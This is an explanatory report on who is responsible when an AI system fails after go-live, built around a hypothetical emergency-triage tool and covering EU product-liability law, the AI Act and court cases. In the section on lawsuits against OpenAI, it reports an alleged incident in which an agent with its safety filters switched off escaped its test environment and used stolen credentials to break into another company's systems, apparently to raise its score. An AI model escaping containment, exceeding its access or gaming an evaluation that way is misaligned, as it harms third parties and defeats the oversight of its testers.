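# Who owns failures that surface after an AI system is declared successfully deployed

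## How responsibility is divided when an AI system goes live

Organisations usually bring in an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a project, with a budget, a team and an end date. The end date is often go-live, when staff begin to use the system in real work and managers declare the project complete. A late failure is a fault or harm that occurs, or that somebody first notices, after go-live, whether weeks or years later. By then several parties share control of the system, chiefly the companies that built it, the organisation that runs it and the people who act on its output. People disagree about which of them should own the failure.

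In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a triage tool for its emergency department from a small software firm. The tool runs on a language model that the firm rents from a much larger company. A nurse types notes on each patient who arrives, and the tool turns them into a score for how soon a doctor should see that patient. After 30 days, waiting times are down and nobody has reported a serious mistake, so the hospital declares the deployment a success and the project team moves on to other work. In month seven, a nurse reviews the records of patients who came back sicker than they left and finds that too many of them had spoken through an interpreter. The tool has been scoring patients who used interpreters as less urgent than it should.

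Nobody yet knows why. Perhaps nurses write shorter notes when they work through an interpreter. Perhaps the software firm chose its cut-off for "urgent" using patients from other hospitals, or the model company changed its model in month four.

### Who can see what, and who can change it

The chain has five parties: the model company, the software firm, the hospital, the clinical staff and the patient. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study with Microsoft funding, concludes that no single party in such a chain fully understands how the whole system works.

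The model company knows how it trained the model, where the model fails in tests and when it last changed, but not how a particular hospital uses it. European law requires companies that build general-purpose models to pass on documentation, but Reed and colleagues point out that this documentation is generic, because the company cannot foresee each customer's setting. Any change the company makes to the model reaches every product that runs on it. A patient suing the company would probably bring a product-liability claim (a claim that a defective product caused the harm) and would have to show that the defect was in the model, not in something others added.

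The software firm, or application builder, knows the instructions it wrote for the model and the cut-off it chose. Such firms are often smaller and less technically capable than the model company, but they fit the model to the setting where harm happens. The firm can move the cut-off or change how the tool handles short notes, but it probably cannot retrain a model that it only rents. Because it sells the tool, it is the more obvious target for a product-liability claim. A regulator's approval would not fully protect it, because authorisation leaves questions of negligence and product liability open, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a medical review. Both companies are developers, a term for whoever builds an AI model or system and usually controls its updates.

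The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own service. It holds the records of what happened to patients afterwards, so it can compare scores with outcomes, which neither company can do without its help. It can add a second check for some patients, change how staff use the tool or switch the tool off, but it cannot see inside the model. Patients can sue it for negligence (failing to take reasonable care). According to the neurology review, retraining a tool locally or using it outside its approved purpose may change who is liable.

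Nurses and doctors are the downstream users, who act on the tool's output. A nurse can overrule one patient's score, but the same faulty tool scores the next patient. A nurse who sees two or three affected patients in a month is unlikely to notice a pattern. Patients can also bring negligence claims against individual clinicians or the hospital that employs them.

Patients see how long they wait and, later, perhaps their diagnosis, but many would not know that software was involved. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) describes health services in Tanzania, Zambia and Ghana that act on the output of AI diagnostic systems without telling patients, requiring human review or giving an explanation that patients could follow. Patients in that position cannot change anything and may not know that there is anybody to sue.

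Better communication between the parties would remove some of this ignorance. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommends that developers tell deployers what a system is for and that deployers report back on its actual effects. But Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a deployer may not know of a risk, and better communication addresses only the first: suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may come from the way separate components interact and so appear only in use. The interpreter fault could well be of this last kind, since neither short notes nor a model that treats a short note as a sign of a mild complaint does harm alone.

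### Four duties

"Owning" a failure that surfaces after deployment can mean having a duty to look for it, explain it, repair it or pay for the harm. Different parties may hold these duties.

Monitoring is the duty that organisations most easily neglect, because stopping has no immediate effect. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides it between developers, who watch the model's accuracy and stability, and the organisations that adopt the model, which check whether it is safe in their own workflow. The paper adds that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough, yet waiting seems to be common. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from a public database of AI failures. Internal monitoring had caught 24 of them (5%), and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases had brought the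 rest to light. The database probably misses many failures that organisations found and fixed quietly, so the true share caught by monitoring is likely higher. Organisations also have a legal reason not to monitor. As Reed and colleagues observe, an organisation that monitors little can plausibly plead ignorance, whereas one that monitors thoroughly produces evidence that it is liable.

Explaining a failure takes knowledge that is spread across several parties. In *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, Liu (2026) imagines a patient who goes into septic shock, a life-threatening response to infection, after a hospital's warning software raised no alert. Telling the patient why would require the hospital's own tests of the software, its accuracy for different groups of patients, the reasons for the alert threshold and the history of staff overriding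 it. For the triage tool, the hospital and the software firm each have some of this information, and only the model company knows what changed in month four.

Someone has to correct the patient's record as well as the software, so that, in Liu's example, the late diagnosis does not keep affecting later care. Liu proposes settling in advance who must respond first to each kind of problem. Repeated overrides and confusion over roles would go to the deployer. Falling accuracy would go to the manufacturer's quality unit and the deployer, and an update that casts doubt on old records would go to the manufacturer, the deployer and the regulator. Liu leaves testing this proposal to future work.

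Courts and insurers decide who pays based on who was at fault or who sold the product. The hospital's insurer might therefore compensate the patients in the triage case even though only the software firm can move the cut-off. A party in that position has a reason to want the fault fixed but cannot fix it. Where nobody has assigned the duties, the result can be what researchers who interviewed people working on hospital AI call a "responsibility vacuum", in which many parties are involved in a necessary task but none claims it.

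### What go-live certifies

On day 30 the hospital knows that the tool works with its records system, that staff can use it, and that nobody has noticed it causing harm. This evidence covers only one month and one version of the software, and it applies mostly to the average patient.

A good overall result can hide a fault. Suppose that 500 seriously ill patients arrive each month and that 20 of them speak through an interpreter. The tool scores three in ten of the interpreter group too low, but only one in ten of the others. In the first month it therefore misses 6 of the 20 and 48 of the other 480, or 54 in all, where a tool that treated everyone alike would have missed 50. The overall miss rate is 10.8% instead of 10%, a difference too small to tell from ordinary variation. If the fault was there from the start, then by the end of month seven the tool has missed 42 of 140 interpreter patients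 instead of the normal 14, and anyone who looks at the group separately can see the problem. Real tools have failed in similar ways. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a population-health algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. The paper adds that a model with this kind of flaw can still do well on conventional measures of accuracy.

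Other late failures do not yet exist on day 30. Drift is a change in data or practice after release that makes a model less accurate. New treatment guidelines can cause it, as can a laboratory's change of equipment, as *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* notes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) followed a score that the US veterans' health service uses to predict which of more than five million patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. It found no significant drift between the scores of 2016 and those of 2018. Of the patients whom the score marked as high-risk in 2016, 18.3% did go into hospital or die, compared with 14.3% for the scores of 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Much of that fall can be explained without a fault in the formula. Hospital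 stays and deaths fell from 3.8% of patients to 3.0% over the period, which would have brought the figure down to about 15% even if the detection and false-alarm rates had not changed. Drift is not inevitable, though, and *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, treats it as a risk to monitor.

Failures also come from new users and new uses. People in the pilot had training and a project team nearby, but those who join later may have neither. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that deviations in use were the most common trigger for recalls among 903 AI-enabled medical devices.

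Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of US-approved AI devices for radiology in which 44.9% had changed software versions. A 30-day trial covers only the version the hospital tried, so after an update the hospital is, strictly speaking, using a system it has not tested.

### Three problems that medicine has counted

Doctors also declare successes and then lose sight of the result, and medical researchers have spent decades measuring what happens next.

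A treated patient is lost to follow-up when they drop out of the records and nobody knows the outcome. Researchers need a cut-off for this, and Egger, Spycher and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up*, counted HIV patients in African treatment programmes as lost if their last visit came more than nine months before the clinic's records closed. Missing patients die more often, so a clinic that counts deaths only among the patients it still sees will report too few. This does not always hold, and *Evidence-based medicine*, a guide to appraising research, notes that some people stay away because they feel well. Researchers can find out with a tracing study, in which they find a sample of the missing patients and record what happened to them. The triage tool has missing patients too, because someone with a low score who gave up waiting and went to another hospital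 does not appear in the first hospital's figures.

Go-live is a handoff, like the transfer of a patient between carers, from a project team that knows the system to a department that has to use it. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, defines a handoff as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility achieved through effective communication", as quoted in AHRQ PSNet's *Inadequate hand-off communication*. By this definition, a handoff is not complete until the receiver has accepted responsibility. The Joint Commission's *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017) estimates that a typical teaching hospital has more than 4,000 handoffs a day. It describes an injured soldier who arrived confused and alone at a rehabilitation unit with a pain-relief pump and a catheter, and a nurse who did not know why he had either.

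Some complications show up long after the operation. Surgeons deal with this by using an attribution window, a fixed period during which a bad outcome counts against whoever performed the procedure. The usual window for deaths is 30 days, the same length as the hospital's trial of its triage tool. Whether 30 days is enough depends on the operation and on the method of counting. *Estimation of the postoperative fatality window in colorectal cancer surgery* (Rutegård, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2025) covers 56,096 planned operations in Sweden and reports that the raised risk of death levelled off after about 24 days, though later in patients over 80 and in those with serious other illness. By contrast, *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* (Mizushima, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) reports that a 30-day count caught between 38.7% and 53.3% of surgery-related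 deaths after cancer operations in Japan, depending on the procedure. But the Japanese study left out operations that did not remove the whole cancer and then treated every death up to day 210 as related to surgery, while the Swedish study separated out a steady background rate of death. A longer window catches more of the deaths that the surgeon caused, but it also counts more deaths from other causes against the surgeon.

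The comparison with medicine is weak in some places. A patient whose wound reopens knows who operated and can come back and complain, whereas the interpreter patients had no reason to suspect a score they never saw. A surgeon's mistake also harms one patient during an operation that ends, but an AI system keeps running, and one defect can reach every customer at once. A supplier's behaviour affects every organisation downstream of it, as Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning score inside a widely used patient-records system, was running in hundreds of US hospitals. When outside researchers tested it at one medical centre, Liu reports, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Medical figures on late harm mostly describe separate events, and they don't show how to count a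 fault that hundreds of hospitals share.

### Four views of who should own a late failure

One view gives late failures to the developer, and another gives them to the deployer. A third relies on the person who uses the output to catch the error before it does harm. The fourth divides ownership among the parties according to what each knows and controls. People who hold these views often agree on the facts of a given case and part over a few more general questions:

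- Who can find the failures among people who never come back, and who actually looks?
- When a system goes live, does responsibility pass to the deployer or get lost on the way?
- Months later, can anybody show which party's decision caused the harm?
- Does one named owner get failures repaired better than several parties who share the job?

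## The case that the developer should own late failures

Supporters of developer ownership argue that the developer alone chose the training data and the tests the system had to pass. If neither included people who speak through an interpreter, a hospital could not have learned that from a successful first month. The developer can also usually change the system after deployment, whereas a hospital bed manufacturer cannot change a bed once it leaves the factory.

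A developer can also pool results from all its customers, which helps it detect faults too small to notice in one place. At the single hospital in the triage example, the fault added only 4 missed patients in the first month. Across 100 such hospitals, the tool would that month miss 600 of 2,000 seriously ill patients who use an interpreter, instead of the normal 200. Anyone who broke down the pooled figures by group would see the problem immediately, but the developer has those figures only if hospitals report what happened to their patients.

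Sometimes the developer can find a pattern without help from customers. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) calculates that this is 630,000 of 900 million weekly users. The figure does not show that the chatbot caused these symptoms. But an organisation with 1,000 users would expect fewer than one such person a week, so it could hardly find a pattern on its own.

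Hilbert also argues on moral grounds that a developer cannot excuse a harmful output by saying that nobody predicted it, because people choose what a machine-learning system should aim for before it learns anything. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, which the company made even though it did not pick the number that came up. The argument applies to the population-health algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for illness, since its designers picked the stand-in. Hilbert gives deployers and users a share of responsibility too, so the argument supports a large role for the developer but not sole ownership.

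### The least-cost-avoider argument

The economic argument goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider by lawyers. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of the harm and of preventing it.

Suppose that 100 hospitals use the triage tool. At each one the fault adds 4 missed patients a month, or 48 a year, and 2 of those 48 suffer an injury that costs $50,000. The harm is then $100,000 a year per hospital and $10 million in total. Several parties could do something about it:

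- The software firm could test the tool separately on interpreter patients and keep the cut-off correct for them. This costs $1 million a year and prevents 80% of the harm.
- Each hospital could audit its own records and add local checks for $50,000 a year. This prevents 60% of the harm, because a hospital cannot alter the tool itself.
- Nurses could rescore every arrival by hand, since they do not know in advance which patients the tool gets wrong. This costs $120,000 a year per hospital and prevents 90%.

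| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Software firm | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Hospitals | $5 million | $4 million | $9 million |
| Nurses | $12 million | $1 million | $13 million |

The software firm is the least-cost avoider here, but whether it acts depends on who has to pay for the harm. If the hospitals pay, each spends $50,000 to avoid $60,000 of harm, and the total cost is $9 million. The firm could avoid $8 million of harm by spending $1 million, but it has little reason to do so when the harm costs it nothing. If the firm has to pay for the harm, it spends the $1 million and the total cost falls to $3 million. The firm would probably pass this on in its price, at about $30,000 per hospital, but each hospital would still be better off than when it bore $90,000 itself.

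Making the firm liable avoids a negotiation among the hospitals. They could in principle reach the same result by contract, because each would gain $70,000 a year from the correction and together they could easily pay for it. But they would first have to know about the fault and then agree on how to split the bill, and each would do best by letting the other 99 pay.

The conclusion depends on the numbers, especially how many customers share the fault. The firm's cost is $1 million whether it has 100 customers or 5. Local audits would be cheaper overall with 14 hospitals or fewer, as they would be for a fault that exists at only one hospital.

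### Software as a product in European law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the revised Product Liability Directive, comes close to this view on who must pay. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian business owner's guide to the new rules, lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product. The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

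A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive's most important change for late failures is to remove that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer that can still patch its system in month seven therefore cannot argue that its responsibility ended at go-live.

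The failure in the triage case had three possible causes. If the software firm chose its cut-off using patients from other hospitals, the defect was there from the start. If the model company's change in month four caused the fault, the defect arose later, but through software that the developers controlled. If short notes were the cause, the hospital seems more responsible, but courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, and short notes are foreseeable when a nurse is working through an interpreter. An injured patient could plausibly have a claim against a developer in any of the three situations. The model company, as a component maker, could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the software firm's design.

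Patients must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume the defect or the link if the patient shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove. The directive gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

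These rules reduce the legal advantage that Reed and colleagues describe in not looking for failures. A developer is liable whether or not it knew about a defect. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere.

The time limits are long compared with a 30-day trial. A patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

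The directive covers a narrower range of harms: death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or financial loss on their own. A patient who needed an interpreter, waited three extra hours and then recovered fully would have no claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

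The new rules apply to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that a correction changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to after 8 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, counts as a new release.

Each country also has to pass its own law. By late summer 2026 Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, but Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, Januschewsky reports. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on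 older rules for a while.

### Monitoring and reporting under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the "provider", its term for the developer, much of the duty to find and repair failures. Article 72 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must follow a written plan and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data can come from deployers, who have their own monitoring duties.

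Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident to the authorities once it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread incidents. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. For medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, the Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental-rights laws.

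The reporting deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. In the triage case, nobody at the software firm knew about the problem for seven months, so the reporting duty would have had no effect in that time unless monitoring had found the problem first.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the main deadline for those uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate has a later deadline, in August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with revisions up to October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

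Companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models must already monitor any that pose what the Act calls systemic risk and report serious incidents, as Reed and colleagues explain. According to DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, the EU's code of practice also requires these companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is done properly (*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). However, systemic risk means harm on a very large scale, so a fault in one triage tool would probably not qualify.

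Software security offers a precedent for strict reporting by manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and submit a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). This duty covers security problems, so a triage score that is simply wrong would not trigger it.

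### The suits against OpenAI and a US draft law

The question has reached US courts before Congress has passed any comparable law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

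California filed a different kind of case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, on 16 November. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. The suit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including one in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hilbert describes what appears to be the same incident. Testers had switched off an agent's safety filters to measure its raw ability, and it broke out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems, apparently to get a better score. This harm came from testing, before any go-live, so a ruling may do more to clarify how carefully developers must watch their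 own models than who is responsible for failures at a customer.

The courts have not decided whether these allegations are true, or what OpenAI would be liable for if they are. They also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is part of a product, for which a maker can be liable, or speech, which the US constitution protects. Hilbert notes that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the judge declined to treat the output as speech at that stage.

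Even a complete victory for the states would not settle the triage case, because OpenAI builds ChatGPT and offers it directly to the public, with no hospital in between to share the blame. A closer parallel is *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that screens job applicants. Blycha and colleagues report that in 2024 a federal court in California let a claim proceed that the vendor had acted as the employer's agent, but the court did not find the vendor liable.

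Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This description fits an agent that breaks into another company's network better than it fits a triage score, which harms a patient only after a nurse acts on it. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

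### Objections from developers

Developers can object that they do not see how customers use their systems. Reed and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses the same model in Frankfurt and London, where the risks may differ in ways the developer probably cannot predict. They conclude that placing the whole burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Such a company might raise its prices, or stop selling to hospitals with unusual patients, including those that treat many people through interpreters, without becoming any more careful.

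Supporters of developer liability reply that a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to find out about it. The developer can make outcome reports a condition of sale, or run its own tests at hospitals with many patients who use interpreters. A single hospital cannot demand data from 99 others. Developer liability works well for faults that many customers share, but badly for a fault that comes from one hospital's practices, which local staff can probably find and correct for much less money. Hospitals may also check less if the developer always pays, although patients can still sue them for negligence.

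A second complaint is that customers change what they buy. A hospital may retrain a tool on its own patients' data, or use it on children when the developer tested it on adults. Hilbert accepts that a developer's liability should shrink when a customer removes its safety guardrails. Under the European directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and sells it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard.

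Supporters of developer ownership can accept this rule without giving up much, since many hospitals buy a finished tool and never retrain it. The developer also keeps control over any changes it authorises. If the software firm sells a tool with an adjustable cut-off, it is probably still responsible for the result when a hospital adjusts the cut-off as the instructions allow.

This view is hardest to defend for open releases, in which a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can download and run it. The company cannot recall the copies or force an update on them, generally does not know who is using them, and may earn no money from them to pay for harm. Most of the reasons for making the developer own late failures therefore do not apply. If these companies were liable for every late failure, some would probably stop publishing weights,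 and hospitals would lose models that they can inspect and run on their own computers.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a software firm builds a model released this way into a triage tool and sells the tool, the firm, not the model's publishers, is liable for defects in the model. The boundary is less clear when a profit-making company gives software away. Januschewsky suspects that the business context matters more than the lack of a price, but is not sure. Hilbert cites audits that found open models less safe than closed ones, and suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility towards those who deploy and use the models without stifling open release.

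European politicians are having a broader version of this argument. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI when somebody was at fault. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back. One Green member dismissed the worry about innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison fits a finished tool that a hospital buys from a software firm better than it fits an open model, whose publisher may not know that anybody has used it to build a triage tool.

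## The case that the deployer should own late failures

The publisher of an open model may not know that a hospital is using it, but the hospital does. Supporters of deployer ownership point out that the hospital in the triage case chose to let software rank its emergency patients. Its managers decided how long a patient with a low score could wait and how many nurses would be free to notice if that patient got worse. The hospital also benefits if waiting times fall, so supporters think it should be responsible for the tool's mistakes too.

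The hospital knows its own patients, too. It books the interpreters, so it could guess more easily than either company that notes from interpreted conversations would be short. It holds the records that eventually exposed the fault, and it can switch the tool off the same day, without first finding out which company caused the problem.

Under deployer ownership, an injured patient complains to the hospital, the only party they have dealt with. The hospital pays and then tries to recover the money from its suppliers. The patient does not have to know that the software firm exists, or work out whether a change to the model in month four contributed to the injury.

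### AI as the deployer's agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, and the other is often liable for what the agent does. In *AI and Liability*, an essay with the data scientist Nathan Sanders, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable if a writer it hires produces wrong summaries, and it is bound by a contract its representative signs in its name. Schneier sees no reason for a different result when software does the same work.

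A different rule would also reward companies for replacing people with software, since they would save the wages and escape the liability. They could honour a chatbot's promises when that suited them and disown the rest.

The comparison with staff has limits. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for an agent or a machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions somebody took against them. They also consider AI agents less predictable than employees, partly because an AI's explanation of a decision may have nothing to do with how it made that decision. A hospital can ask a nurse why she keeps scoring the same patients too low and train her to do better, but it can't reliably do either with a rented model. Even so, Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible to its regulator, while making suppliers accountable for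 the risks they add.

### Deployers' duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives deployers a substantial share of the work after go-live. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of the rule, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the developer's instructions for use;
- assign competent, trained people with the authority to oversee the system;
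- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system and pass relevant information to the developer;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- suspend use, and alert the developer or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system may be unsafe even when staff follow the instructions;
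- report serious incidents immediately, to the developer first.

If the deployer cannot reach the developer, the deployer takes on the developer's reporting duty. For triage tools, these rules and the developer's duties start in December 2027.

A hospital could comply with all of this and still miss the interpreter fault, because it has to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, which may not tell it to compare patients by language. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for failures that surface late. If the hospital keeps logs for only six months, a nurse who reports the fault at the end of month nine will find none from before the model company's change in month four. The Act does require a retention period that suits the system's purpose, and other laws may require a longer one, so a careful hospital would keep its logs for years.

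The duty to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it might have helped more. It applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended Act, shows that they must name the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms each might suffer. Somebody doing this assessment at the hospital could well have thought of patients who need an interpreter. However, in similar cases the deployer may rely on an assessment the developer has already made, and it has to revise its own only when it considers that something has changed.

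### When a deployer takes over the developer's duties

Some deployers take on the developer's duties as well. The European Commission's *Article 25* covers an organisation that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. A hospital would do the last of these if it adapted a general office chatbot to rank emergency patients. The Act treats such an organisation as the system's provider, so it must have a quality management system and technical documentation, put the system through the required assessment, and correct faults.

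The original developer stops being the provider of that system. It must still hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. It does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. People can still argue over whether local retraining or a new cut-off qualifies. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, reported in June that the Commission was still preparing guidelines.

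The change of role is reasonable when a hospital rebuilds a tool for a use the developer never tested, but it could discourage repairs. Suppose the hospital finds the interpreter fault and writes a correction that raises those patients' scores. If that counts as a substantial modification, the hospital takes over the software firm's duties. Its lawyers might prefer to wait for the firm to fix the fault, or to switch the tool off. The firm can remove this obstacle by building in an adjustable cut-off and covering the adjustments in its own assessment.

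The Commission takes a narrower approach to general-purpose models. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, and that its duties then cover only the modification.

### Air Canada and Rite Aid

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the usual starting point for cases against deployers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot advised that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page on which the airline said it did not accept claims after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

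Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The customer, Moffatt, won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

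Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Moffatt did not need any to win, which is a real advantage of deployer ownership for the person harmed. But the tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligence, and the airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care. A company that had tested and monitored its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. The decision also does not bind other courts. Business Law Today acknowledges that it did not come from a court, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. A German court has since held Google liable for its AI search summaries, but Google both builds and runs that system.

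Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from outside suppliers to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before deployment or monitored it regularly afterwards. The company disputed the allegations but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The FTC thus pursued a deployer for failing to monitor a system that others had built, although the settlement left the allegations unproven.

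### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2023 case over software that screens job applicants, the plaintiffs sued the vendor but no employers. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected by all of them, often within minutes. Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that US discrimination law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, so a company that takes over part of the hiring process can be directly liable. Schneier argues that the deployer answers for the software as its agent, whereas the alleged agent in *Mobley* is the software company.

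This theory still leaves much of the liability with the deployer. The judge, Rita Lin, contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program, who takes no part in the decision when an employer uses the program to filter out applicants over 40. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), a consultant's account of the case, reports that the age claim therefore leaves out applicants whom an employer screened only on its own criteria. Chang would also hold the employer alone liable if it ran an open model itself, because the model's publisher hasn't agreed to do anything on the employer's behalf. Employers keep considerable control even over Workday's tools, since they can reconfigure features, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract.

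The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday responded that its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. On 10 November it asked the court to reject a class action that could include millions of applicants, and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

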